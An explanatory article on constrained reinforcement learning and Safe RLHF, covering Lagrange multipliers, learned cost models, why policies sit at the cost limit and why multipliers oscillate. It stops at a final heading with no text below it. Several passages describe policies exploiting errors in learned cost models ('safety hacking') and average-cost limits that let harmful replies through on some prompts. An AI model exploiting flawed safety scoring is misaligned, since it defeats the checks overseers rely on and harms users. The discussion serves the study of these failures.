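# Boundary-hugging and oscillation when policies are optimized against learned safety costs

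## Reward, cost limits and multipliers

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an AI system to do a task well while keeping some measure of harm under a limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system acts, gets a score, and adjusts so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The constrained version adds a second score that measures harm, and the limit applies to that score. Much of the research concerns robots and other control problems, but since 2023 researchers have also applied the method to language models.

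Take a simple robot in a simulated room. It earns reward for getting closer to a goal, and it incurs a cost of 1 for every time step it spends touching a hazard. The quickest route runs straight through the hazards, so a robot that learns from reward alone will learn to plough through them. (Safety Gym and the later Safety-Gymnasium, two standard collections of test tasks, contain many rooms like this.)

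*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer. Of two candidate replies, a complete, well-organized answer is more helpful, while a refusal that mentions the legal risks is less harmful. A developer who combines helpfulness and harm into a single score has to decide in advance how much weight to give each. Scoring them separately lets the developer set a limit on harm instead and leave the weighting to training.

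### The constrained decision problem

A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the system acts. It is usually a neural network that takes in the current situation and gives out a probability for each possible action. At time step $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, and receives a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$. Adding these up over a run, and averaging over many runs, gives the expected total reward and the expected total cost:

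$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number a little below 1, makes later steps count for less. The states, actions, rewards and costs, together with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next and a cost limit $d$, make up a constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take the formalism from a 1999 work by Eitan Altman. The problem is then

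$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

The policies that satisfy the inequality form the feasible region.

The limit applies to the average cost over runs. Suppose $d=25$, and the robot touches nothing in nine runs out of ten but spends 200 steps wedged against a hazard in the tenth. Its average cost is 20, which is within the limit.

The chatbot fits the same scheme with a single step, where the prompt $x$ is the state and the whole reply $y$ is the action, so each sum has one term. Dai and colleagues first wrote their constraint to cover every possible reply, then applied it to the average instead, because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee that every reply satisfies it.

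### A price on cost

Standard training algorithms maximize one number and have no place for a side condition. The usual way round this is to fold the condition into the number, using a weight $\lambda\ge 0$ called the Lagrange multiplier:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

This expression is the Lagrangian. Training searches for the policy that maximizes it and the multiplier that minimizes it. If cost exceeds the limit, the bracketed term is positive and a larger $\lambda$ subtracts more from the score. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls the multiplier a "learned price of constraint violation".

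The multiplier $\lambda$ can change which policy scores higher. In an invented example, a reckless policy earns reward 30 at cost 40, a careful one earns 22 at cost 20, and the cost limit is 25. At $\lambda=0.2$ the reckless policy scores higher, with $30-0.2\times15=27$ against $22+0.2\times5=23$. At $\lambda=0.5$ the careful policy scores higher, with 24.5 against 22.5. The two tie at $\lambda=0.4$, where the reckless policy's 8 extra units of reward equal the penalty on its 20 extra units of cost.

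A fixed multiplier $\lambda$ can work in principle, but nobody knows the right value beforehand. If it is too low, the policy exceeds the cost limit, and if it is too high, the policy gives up reward unnecessarily. Spoor and colleagues trained policies at 25 fixed values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10 on eight simulated robot tasks and found that the best value depended heavily on the task. Such a sweep requires training the whole system many times, which takes a lot of compute for a small robot and is almost infeasible for a large language model.

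So most methods adjust the multiplier as training goes along. After each round, the algorithm measures the policy's average cost and applies

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Here are three updates with invented costs, for $d=25$, $\eta=0.01$ and a starting price of 0.30.

| Round | Measured cost | Cost minus limit | New multiplier |
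|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | +15 | 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45 |
| 2 | 31 | +6 | 0.45 + 0.06 = 0.51 |
| 3 | 19 | −6 | 0.51 − 0.06 = 0.45 |

The multiplier rises while the measured cost is over the limit of 25, and the robot gradually becomes more careful. Once the cost drops below 25, the multiplier starts to fall. The $\max$ stops it from going negative, which would reward the robot for hitting hazards. This only matters near zero. For example, if the multiplier had been 0.02 before the third round, the sum would have been −0.04 and the rule would have set the multiplier to 0.

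The rule is popular largely because it is easy to add to an existing algorithm. The developer must still choose the starting multiplier and the step size. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to a software library for this kind of training, warns that large values of either can leave the system with low reward, while small values can let it violate the cost limit.

### Cost models and cost critics

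We have not yet said where the costs come from. In practice, they may come from one or both of two different neural networks, which are easy to confuse.

In the simulated room, the simulator registers every contact with a hazard, so nobody has to learn what counts as harm. Training still needs a forecast. A robot rolling at full speed towards a hazard has incurred no cost yet, though it is about to. A cost critic supplies the forecast: it is a network $Q_C(s,a)$ that predicts the total future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the current policy from then on. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, give the standard way of fitting one. Each observed step moves the prediction part of the way towards

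$$c+\gamma\,Q_C(s',a'),$$

the cost just incurred plus the discounted prediction for the next state $s'$ and next action $a'$. If the robot has touched nothing on this step but the critic predicts a cost of 6 from the next one, then with $\gamma=0.99$ the target is 5.94. The target contains the critic's own output, so an error about one state can spread to the states that lead to it. The correct answer also changes whenever the policy changes.

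The chatbot has the opposite difficulty. No simulator registers harm in a paragraph of text, so developers train a cost model $c(x,y)$ on human judgements to score how harmful a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is. People find it easier to compare two replies than to put a number on one, and most of the data therefore consists of pairs. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the scores to the comparisons:

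$$P(y_1\text{ judged more harmful than }y_2)=\sigma\big(c(x,y_1)-c(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the annotators' choices as well as possible. Training the reward model uses the same formula, with "more helpful" in place of "more harmful".

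The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves every probability unchanged. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the zero level of a reward model as arbitrary for each prompt. A cost model needs a meaningful zero, and Dai and colleagues get one by also asking annotators to label each reply safe or unsafe. Their training loss favors positive scores for unsafe replies and negative scores for safe ones, as if comparing each reply with an imaginary one on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of 0. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) treats safety labels on whole robot trajectories in the same way.

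Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the labels do not fix the cost model's zero point firmly enough. Five replies to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five labels, and training the model to separate two harmless replies can push the slightly worse one above zero, into "unsafe". This imbalance is less serious than it sounds, because Dai and colleagues' loss includes both replies' labels with every comparison, and two safe replies can be separated while both stay below zero. But Pandit and colleagues also show that the cost model from Safe RLHF scores some plainly safe replies as unsafe, including one that tells a novelist's character to call a locksmith. They attribute some of these errors to trigger words, so the examples show that the level of the scores can be wrong but do not establish why.

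Cost critics and cost models need different checks. A cost critic can be tested by running the policy and adding up the costs, as Gao and colleagues did when they compared their critics' predictions with averages over 1,000 episodes. This test can't expose a bad cost model, because the model produces the costs being added up, so only fresh human judgements will reveal its errors. Some systems use a cost model to score the finished reply and a critic to predict that score from a partial one, so they have both kinds of error at once.

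### Why the level of cost matters

Reward maximization is forgiving about levels. If a reward model scores every reply 5 points too high, every policy's expected reward goes up by 5 and the best policy is still the best. What it mostly needs is the right ranking. (Mostly, because the size of the gaps still matters when a policy has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one.)

A constraint compares cost with a fixed limit, so a constant error in the cost model's scores can change whether a policy passes. If the model scores every reply 5 points too low, a policy that is truly 4 points over the limit will pass, even though the model ranks every pair of replies correctly.

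The error also need not be a uniform shift. Suppose four robot runs have true costs of 0, 1, 2 and 37, and a learned model scores them 0, 1, 2 and 5. The order is right, but the true average is 10 and the estimated average is 2, so the policy passes a limit of 5 when its true average cost is twice that. Li and colleagues argue that Bradley–Terry training tends to produce this kind of error. Real safety costs often have a long upper tail, since a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to get into further trouble, while the fitted scores come out roughly symmetric. Comparisons carry little information about how bad the worst runs are, even though those runs can account for most of the average.

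### Staying near a reference model

Language-model training adds one more term. Developers start from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model already trained to follow instructions, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The charge is the KL penalty. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

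The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The penalty helps keep the language fluent and discourages the policy from drifting towards strange text on which the reward and cost models have had little or no training.

With the penalty in place, and the multiplier held fixed, the problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

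where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. (The term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy and drops out.) Define a new policy by

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{w(x,y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)},\qquad w(x,y)=e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta},$$

with $Z(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. A line of algebra turns the objective into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)$. The first part does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi_\lambda$. So $\pi_\lambda$ is the optimum. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, prove the result in this form, and *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) has an earlier version with a safety score in place of a cost.

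The best policy is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted. Say the reference model gives a bland reply 90% of the time and a vivid but harmful one 10% of the time. The bland reply has reward 1 and cost 0, the harmful one has reward 3 and cost 2, and $\beta=1$. With $\lambda=0$, the harmful reply's share rises to 45%. With $\lambda=1$, the cost cancels the extra reward and the share returns to 10%. With $\lambda=2$, it falls to about 1.5%, and raising $\lambda$ further shrinks it but never to zero.

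The exponential can also magnify scoring errors. If the cost model scores a harmful reply 1 too low, then with $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=1$ that reply gets $e$, or about 2.7, times the weight it should have. With $\beta=0.1$ the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it also favors replies whose cost is scored too low.

When more reward can only come with more cost, the optimized policy tends to hug the boundary, settling where estimated cost equals the limit. The policy can also oscillate near that limit. *SGPC* (2026) describes how a falling multiplier lets reward dominate again, which pushes the policy back over the limit. Optimization can also exploit errors in the learned cost measure, favouring outputs that pass the learned test but fail the true one. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto,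 2026) studies systems that pick the best of many sampled replies and calls this outcome safety hacking.

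## Why the best policy sits at the cost limit

When allowing more cost would bring more reward, the best policy within the limit is one whose cost equals the limit, so boundary-hugging is not necessarily a fault in training.

The two invented robot policies from earlier are reckless (reward 30, cost 40) and careful (reward 22, cost 20), and the cost limit is 25. The careful policy leaves 5 units of allowed cost unused. If the robot instead picks a policy at random before each run, reckless a quarter of the time and careful otherwise, its average cost is $0.75\times20+0.25\times40=25$, exactly the limit. Its average reward is 24, 2 more than the careful policy earns alone.

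*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) cites a well-known result that some random mixture of two deterministic policies is optimal for any constrained decision problem with finitely many states and actions and a single constraint.

### Complementary slackness

The robot's improvement works for any policy $\pi$ whose cost is below the limit $d$, as long as some other policy $\pi'$ has higher reward, whatever its cost. Using $\pi'$ in a small enough fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs, and $\pi$ in the rest, keeps the average cost within the limit and raises the average reward by $\varepsilon\,(J_R(\pi')-J_R(\pi))$, so $\pi$ was not the best policy. A best policy can therefore be below the limit only if no policy has higher reward, even among those that exceed the limit.

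In terms of the multiplier, the best policy $\pi^*$ and the best multiplier $\lambda^*$ satisfy

$$\lambda^*\ge 0,\qquad J_C(\pi^*)\le d,\qquad \lambda^*\big(J_C(\pi^*)-d\big)=0.$$

The last equation, called complementary slackness, means that either the multiplier is zero and the cost term drops out of training, or the cost equals the limit. The equation requires that mixtures are available and that at least one policy has a cost strictly below $d$ (Slater's condition). Under these conditions, the highest value of the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$ equals the best reward within the limit, $J_R(\pi^*)$. If $\lambda^*$ were positive and $\pi^*$ cost less than $d$, the Lagrangian of $\pi^*$ would exceed $J_R(\pi^*)$, which is impossible.

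Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, build this condition into an algorithm that chooses among ready-made controllers for a drone or a building. In each round the algorithm finds the smallest weight on cost that brings the estimated cost within the budget. If the estimate is within budget without any weight, the weight is zero. Sometimes a tiny increase in the weight makes the estimated cost jump from above the budget to below it, and then the algorithm mixes the two neighbouring policies so that the estimate equals the budget exactly. (The weight also has a cap, so there is a third case in which even the largest weight leaves the cost too high.)

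Hugging does not occur when the limit is loose. With $d=45$, the reckless policy's cost of 40 is already within the limit, and nothing pushes it up to 45. Hugging also does not occur when the safest behavior earns the most reward. If every collision knocked the robot off course and wasted time, the fastest route would also be the safest.

Otherwise, nothing in the problem favours a policy for being safer than the limit requires. Spoor and colleagues note that safety requirements usually saturate, so once a system meets the threshold, further cuts in cost do not count as added safety. Some designers regard unused allowance as waste. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020) points out that relaxing an active constraint can only improve performance, so it aims to keep active constraints nearly tight.

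### The multiplier as a price

Write $V(d)$ for the best reward available under the limit $d$. No policy's Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$ exceeds $V(d)$, and rearranging gives, for every policy $\pi$,

$$J_R(\pi)\le V(d)+\lambda^*\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

A policy can earn more reward than the best policy within the cost limit only by exceeding that limit, and it gains at most $\lambda^*$ in reward for each unit of excess cost. Pandit and colleagues use this bound to show that a few high-reward rounds that exceed the limit cannot offset much poor performance in their algorithm's other rounds.

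For the robot, raising the cost limit from 25 to 26 lets the reckless share grow from 25% to 30%, which raises the average reward from 24 to 24.4. The extra unit of allowed cost adds 0.4 units of reward, which equals the multiplier at which the two policies tied. The multiplier can therefore be read as a price, the reward gained per extra unit of allowed cost. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) calls this the usual interpretation of a multiplier.

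Plotting $V(d)$ against $d$ gives the reward–cost frontier, and $\lambda^*$ is its slope at the chosen limit. Because policies can be mixed, the frontier never gets steeper as the limit rises. $\lambda^*$ therefore falls or stays level, and it reaches zero where the limit stops binding.

Spoor and colleagues traced approximate frontiers for their eight simulated tasks by training ten policies at each of the 25 fixed multipliers and plotting average total reward, or return, against average cost. On the Circle task, return climbs steeply up to a cost of about 20 and barely rises after that. On the Button task, the slope is fairly even. For Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit, the curve is steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. An exact frontier could not steepen like this, so the last bend probably comes from imperfect training or from smoothing over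 noisy runs. Because the training code rescales the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient, the multipliers in this sweep are not the slopes of the frontier.

The same study also ran the basic multiplier update at two limits per task, with ten runs at each. This table gives the average cost over the last 5% of training.

| Task | Lower limit | Final cost | Higher limit | Final cost |
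|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 9.6 | 25 | 19.9 |
| Goal | 10 | 9.1 | 25 | 25.5 |
| Button | 10 | 7.8 | 25 | 26.7 |
| Push | 10 | 8.9 | 25 | 25.4 |
| Hopper | 25 | 24.5 | 400 | 357.8 |
| Walker2d | 25 | 22.6 | 400 | 381.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 22.3 | 400 | 315.4 |
| Ant | 25 | 27.8 | 400 | 323.5 |

The final cost follows the limit. This is better evidence of hugging than a single run that happens to end near 25, because only the limit changes, not the task or the algorithm. The match is rough, though. At a limit of 400, the policies ended 5% to 21% below it, and on three of the four navigation tasks (the first four rows), the average cost ended slightly over 25.

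The returns allow a crude estimate of the price. On Goal, going from the lower limit to the higher one raised return from 6.6 to 22.8, or about 1 unit for each extra unit of cost. On Button, return rose from 0.5 to 5.6, or about 0.27 per unit. On Circle it stayed near 42 while the cost doubled, so the policies moved towards the limit without gaining anything. The update rule may explain this, because it lets the multiplier fall whenever cost is below the limit, even if extra cost earns nothing. (The level return does not fit well with the steep part of the Circle frontier. But returns at the higher limit had a standard deviation of about 10 across runs, so I would not put much weight on either.)

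### Two responses to one prompt

Now suppose a chatbot has two possible responses to a prompt. Response A has reward 1 and cost −1. Response B is harmful, with reward 3 and cost +1. The expected cost must be at most 0. If the policy gives B with probability $p$, then

$$J_R=(1-p)\cdot1+p\cdot3=1+2p,\qquad J_C=(1-p)\cdot(-1)+p\cdot1=2p-1.$$

Reward grows with $p$, so the best policy makes $p$ as large as the limit allows, which is $p=1/2$, with reward 2 and cost exactly 0. If the limit rose by a small amount $\delta$, $p$ could rise by $\delta/2$ and reward by $\delta$, so the multiplier is 1. The Lagrangian gives the same multiplier, because up to a constant A scores $1+\lambda$ and B scores $3-\lambda$, and the two tie at $\lambda=1$. The best policy always gives B when $\lambda$ is below 1 and always gives A when it is above 1. At $\lambda=1$ every mixture scores the same, so the limit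 is needed to pick out $p=1/2$.

A KL penalty changes the multiplier needed and can stop the limit from binding. If the reference model gives B 10% of the time, B's share at $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=0$ is 45%, as in the earlier example of the bland and vivid replies. The average cost is then about −0.10, which is below the limit, so no multiplier is needed. With $\beta=0.5$, B's share would be 86%, and a multiplier of about 0.45 would bring it down to half.

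The penalty also removes the sudden switch from B to A. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, prove the general version for a constraint that sets a floor under a second score. In the notation for costs, their result is

$$\frac{dJ_C(\pi_\lambda)}{d\lambda}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda}\,c(x,y)\big].$$

Average cost falls smoothly as the multiplier $\lambda$ rises, as long as the available responses differ in cost. So if the policy trained with $\lambda=0$ exceeds the limit, the best policy has an average cost exactly at the limit; otherwise, the multiplier is zero.

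Their experiment maximizes a safety score subject to a floor on helpfulness, the reverse of the usual arrangement. They took about 74,000 prompts, each with two ready-made responses, from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons, and fitted both scores to those comparisons. The policy chose only how often to give each response. The reference policy had an average helpfulness of −0.8867, and always choosing the more helpful response would have scored about −0.545. They set the floor 70% of the way between the two, at −0.6473. After 1,000 updates of the multiplier, the policy's helpfulness was −0.6479, 0.0006 short of the floor. It could have gone well above the floor, but the objective did not reward extra helpfulness. On 7,000 test examples, its helpfulness was −0.6287, slightly above the floor.

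This example shows boundary-hugging clearly, but it is not a hard test. The policy followed an explicit formula and generated no text. Both scores were learned, so we can't tell from this result whether people would find the chosen responses helpful.

### Average limits and individual cases

In the two-response example, the constraint holds exactly, yet half of the responses are harmful. As with the robot that spent one run in ten wedged against a hazard, a limit on average cost does not limit the cost of each case. Pandit and colleagues state that the best policy in their benchmark may exceed the budget in some situations if it stays under budget in others. Latham and Moharrami say that their guarantee does not cover each prompt or each response.

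The harmless response's score also affects how often the policy can give B. If the cost model gave A a score of −9 instead of −1, the average cost would be $10p-9$, and the policy could give B 90% of the time, even though B would be just as harmful as before.

The same thing can happen across prompts. Suppose 80% of prompts are harmless requests, such as for recipes, where every reply scores −2, and the other 20% offer the choice between A and B. A policy that always gives B on those prompts has an average cost of $0.8\times(-2)+0.2\times1=-1.4$, which is well within the limit. The multiplier is zero, and everyone who asks the dangerous question gets the harmful answer. Adding harmless prompts to the training set therefore loosens the limit on harm. Robot tasks whose cost counts hazard contacts are less exposed to this, because a count cannot go below zero. With $d=25$, a run with no contacts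 can offset at most 25 units of excess in other runs, whereas a cost model's score may have no lower bound.

Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). They fine-tuned a language model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses scored as unsafe. Training against the average constraint did not make the model safer. When they penalized the excess cost of each response instead, the number of unsafe responses fell.

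They also tested models trained with Safe RLHF, where a score above 0 counts as unsafe. One based on Alpaca-7B had an average cost of −12.5, but 9% of its responses scored above 0. Another, based on Llama 3.2 3B, averaged −6.9 with 23% above 0. Neither policy was hugging a limit of 0, so an average far inside the limit does not guarantee safe individual responses either. (A learned cost model supplied all these scores, and its own errors come on top.)

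Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* that limiting only the average cost leaves rare, very harmful responses uncontrolled, so they constrain the whole distribution of costs. Pandit and colleagues keep the average in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* because a limit on every response would make training depend on the worst response in an enormous space, which they expect to be brittle.

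### When the cost is only an estimate

The examples so far have assumed that the cost is known. In practice, training uses an estimate, $\hat J_C$, and the policy settles where $\hat J_C=d$. The true cost is $J_C=\hat J_C+e$, where $e$ is the error for that policy. At the estimated limit, the true cost is therefore $d+e$, which is over the limit whenever $e$ is positive. If the error is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the optimizer has not favoured policies with a particular kind of error, the policy violates the limit half the time. A more accurate estimate makes the violation smaller but no less likely. A small error does not push a policy over the limit if its cost is well below it.

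"Half the time" here means in half of the policies a developer would get by repeating the whole process with fresh data, not the half of responses that were harmful in the example above. The error $e$ is in an average, so independent errors on many responses largely cancel, but errors that the cost model makes in the same direction on many responses do not.

A satellite design study by Sapin, Cousin and colleagues (2026), *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties*, comes close to this ideal case. They maximized the working life of one of two telecommunications satellites that share a launch. The best design lasted 20.4 years. It sat exactly on its limits for propellant load and the time to reach its final orbit, and met three other limits with room to spare. They then let 18 inputs, such as thruster efficiency and the accuracy of the fuel gauge, vary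 randomly around their assumed values. The design broke the orbit time limit in 50.45% of cases and the propellant limit in 50.30%, but practically never broke the other three. The uncertainty here was in the physical inputs, but the same arithmetic applies to uncertainty in a learned constraint.

Engineers also optimize against learned constraints when they cannot write a requirement as a formula and fit a model to it instead. In *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) warn that optimizers push solutions toward extreme points, so even small errors in the model often lead to solutions that break the true constraint.

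Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, measured how often designs optimized against a learned requirement fail the true one. They simulated a methane reactor, a chemical plant and a water network, each with one learned requirement, such as a minimum water pressure. In each of five repetitions, a solver looked for the best design under 200 different objectives. The designs failed the true requirement 49% of the time for the reactor, 37% for the chemical plant and 51% for the water network.

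Symmetric error cannot fully explain those figures, even though they are close to the predicted half. Thind and colleagues also added a margin that covered the model's error at roughly 90% of random inputs. If the solver's designs were like random inputs, at most about one in ten should have failed, but the failure rates hardly changed, at 48.5%, 35.2% and 48.5%. The solver tends to pick designs where the model errs in their favour, and the same selection effect applies to cost critics.

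Further tests on the reactor and the plant support this reading. In almost every run, the margin covered the solver's designs less often than random inputs equally close to the boundary, so closeness alone does not explain the failures. When Thind and colleagues added a strong enough penalty to pull the solver away from the boundary towards a known safe point, the margin covered every returned design in 28 of 30 runs.

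## Why the multiplier and the measured cost oscillate

An average cost close to the limit can hide large swings. Spoor and colleagues reported averaged final costs, so a policy that stayed at a cost of 25 could produce the same figure as one that kept swinging between 10 and 40.

The multiplier and the measured cost often oscillate. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trained simulated robots with the basic multiplier update. In most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried, the cost oscillated, or overshot the limit and settled slowly. OmniSafe's *Case Study* reports large fluctuations on four tasks and attributes them to how hard it is to choose the starting multiplier and the step size. Those settings matter, but the tendency to oscillate comes from the update rule itself.

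### Delay

The multiplier adds up past violations, so it is still high when the policy has become safe. In the earlier three-round example, the cost fell to 19 in the third round, below the limit of 25, but the multiplier ended that round at 0.45, compared with 0.30 at the start. The multiplier takes several more rounds below the limit to come down, and during those rounds the policy gives up more reward than the limit requires. The multiplier then falls too far, and the cost rises above the limit again.

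Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, worked out the mathematics for neural networks, and Stooke and colleagues restate it for reinforcement learning. The one-dimensional case shows the idea. Suppose a single number $x$, the average cost, describes the policy, and $V(x)$ is the best reward available at that cost, as on the reward–cost frontier. Writing a dot for the rate of change during training,

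$$\dot x=V'(x)-\lambda,\qquad \dot\lambda=\eta\,(x-d).$$

The cost rises while an extra unit of it adds more to the reward than the penalty $\lambda$ takes away. The multiplier rises while the cost is over the limit. (The unit of time is chosen so that the policy's own speed is 1.) Both stop changing when $x=d$ and $\lambda$ equals the slope of the frontier there. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

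$$\ddot x+b\,\dot x+\eta\,(x-d)=0,\qquad b=-V''(x).$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The multiplier pulls the cost towards the limit like a spring of stiffness $\eta$. The damping coefficient $b$ measures how quickly the frontier flattens as cost rises. If $b$ is constant, the cost oscillates whenever $b^2<4\eta$.

If $b=0.2$ and $\eta=0.1$, then $b^2=0.04$, far below $4\eta=0.4$. One cycle lasts $2\pi/\sqrt{\eta-b^2/4}=2\pi/0.3$, or about 21 time units, and each swing is about 12% as large as the one a cycle earlier. If the cost peaks at 40 with a limit of 25, it falls to 19.7 half a cycle later and rises to 26.8 at the end of the cycle.

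The multiplier keeps rising as long as the cost is over the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast. It therefore peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit. Without damping, that is exactly a quarter of a cycle after the cost peaked. With the damping in this example it is slightly later, 6.3 time units out of 21. Stooke and colleagues recorded the same quarter-cycle lag while training a four-legged robot to press buttons. They point out that it is typical of badly tuned integral control, where a controller responds only to the accumulated error. (Their remedy, PID control, also responds to the current error and its trend.)

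With many policy parameters, $b$ becomes a matrix built from the second derivatives of reward and cost. Platt and Barr proved that if this matrix is positive definite, so that there is damping in every direction, and the variables stay bounded, the system settles on the constraint. In one of their examples, recovering a codeword from a noisy signal, the objective was linear, which corresponds to a straight frontier with $b=0$, and the oscillations did not die out.

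Changing the step size $\eta$ can stop the oscillation, but it can also lower the reward or prolong violations. In the spring equation, a larger $\eta$ gives faster cycles and a smaller overshoot for the same initial error in the multiplier. Stooke and colleagues saw this on another task with the four-legged robot. As they raised the step size, the oscillations became shorter and smaller and finally disappeared, but the reward fell too. A very small $\eta$ also prevents oscillation, but violations then last a long time. With $b=0.2$ and $\eta=0.001$, an excess cost takes nearly 200 time units to shrink by about two thirds.

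### A response that is too steep

A policy that adjusts instantly can oscillate as well. Consider again the chatbot with two possible responses to a prompt, A with reward 1 and cost −1, and the harmful B with reward 3 and cost +1, under a cost limit of 0. Suppose the reference model gives each response half the time, and training fully re-optimizes the policy after every change in the multiplier. By the exact solution for a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, B's share is $\sigma(2(1-\lambda)/\beta)$. The average cost is then $\tanh((1-\lambda)/\beta)$, where $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. So each update does this:

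$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta\tanh\!\Big(\frac{1-\lambda}{\beta}\Big).$$

At $\lambda=1$ the cost is 0, so the multiplier does not change. Near this point, $\tanh z$ is nearly equal to $z$, so each update multiplies the distance from 1 by about $1-\eta/\beta$. The distance shrinks only if $\eta<2\beta$. When $\eta$ is between $\beta$ and $2\beta$, the multiplier overshoots 1 on every update, but by less each time, and when $\eta$ is above $2\beta$ the overshoots grow.

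With $\beta=0.04$ and $\eta=0.1$, the step is too large. A run that starts very close to the right multiplier moves away from it:

| Update | Multiplier | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.010 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.986 | 67% |
| 2 | 1.020 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.974 | 79% |
| 4 | 1.031 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.966 | 85% |
| 6 | 1.035 | 15% |

The run ends up alternating between about 14% and 86% harmful responses. Any two successive updates average 50%, which is exactly the limit. The multiplier moves by only about 0.07, so a chart of it could look almost flat while the policy changes drastically.

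In general, the average cost changes with the multiplier at a rate equal to the variance of the cost divided by $\beta$, as Latham and Moharrami's formula shows. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) gives a matching bound for the dual function, which is the highest value of the Lagrangian for each multiplier. The curvature of this function is at most $G/\beta$ for some constant $G$. Updating the multiplier amounts to gradient descent on the dual function, so the updates are stable for steps below $2\beta/G$. In the two-response example, the variance is at most 1, so the limit is again $2\beta$.

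Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, prove a similar bound for sequences of decisions. In place of a KL penalty, they add an entropy bonus of strength $\tau$, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random. For one constraint, their analysis allows multiplier steps up to $\tau(1-\gamma)^3$, which is a millionth of $\tau$ when the discount factor is 0.99. This is a worst-case bound, and far larger steps may work in practice. Still, a weaker bonus or penalty lets the policy get closer to the best reward within the limit but makes the policy's response to the multiplier steeper.

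Computing the best multiplier for the current policy at every round avoids step sizes but makes the oscillation worse, as Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. With the policy held fixed, the term to minimize, $\lambda(d-J_C)$, is linear in $\lambda$, so the best multiplier is zero when cost is below the limit and the largest allowed value when cost is above it. Under a limit of 25, measured costs of 24.9 and 25.1 lead to opposite extremes, even if the measurements are perfect. Engineers call this bang-bang control. Stooke and colleagues came close to it on the button task by raising the step size from 0.001 to 0.1. The multiplier jumped between extremes and the robot ended with less reward.

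### When no multiplier gives the right policy

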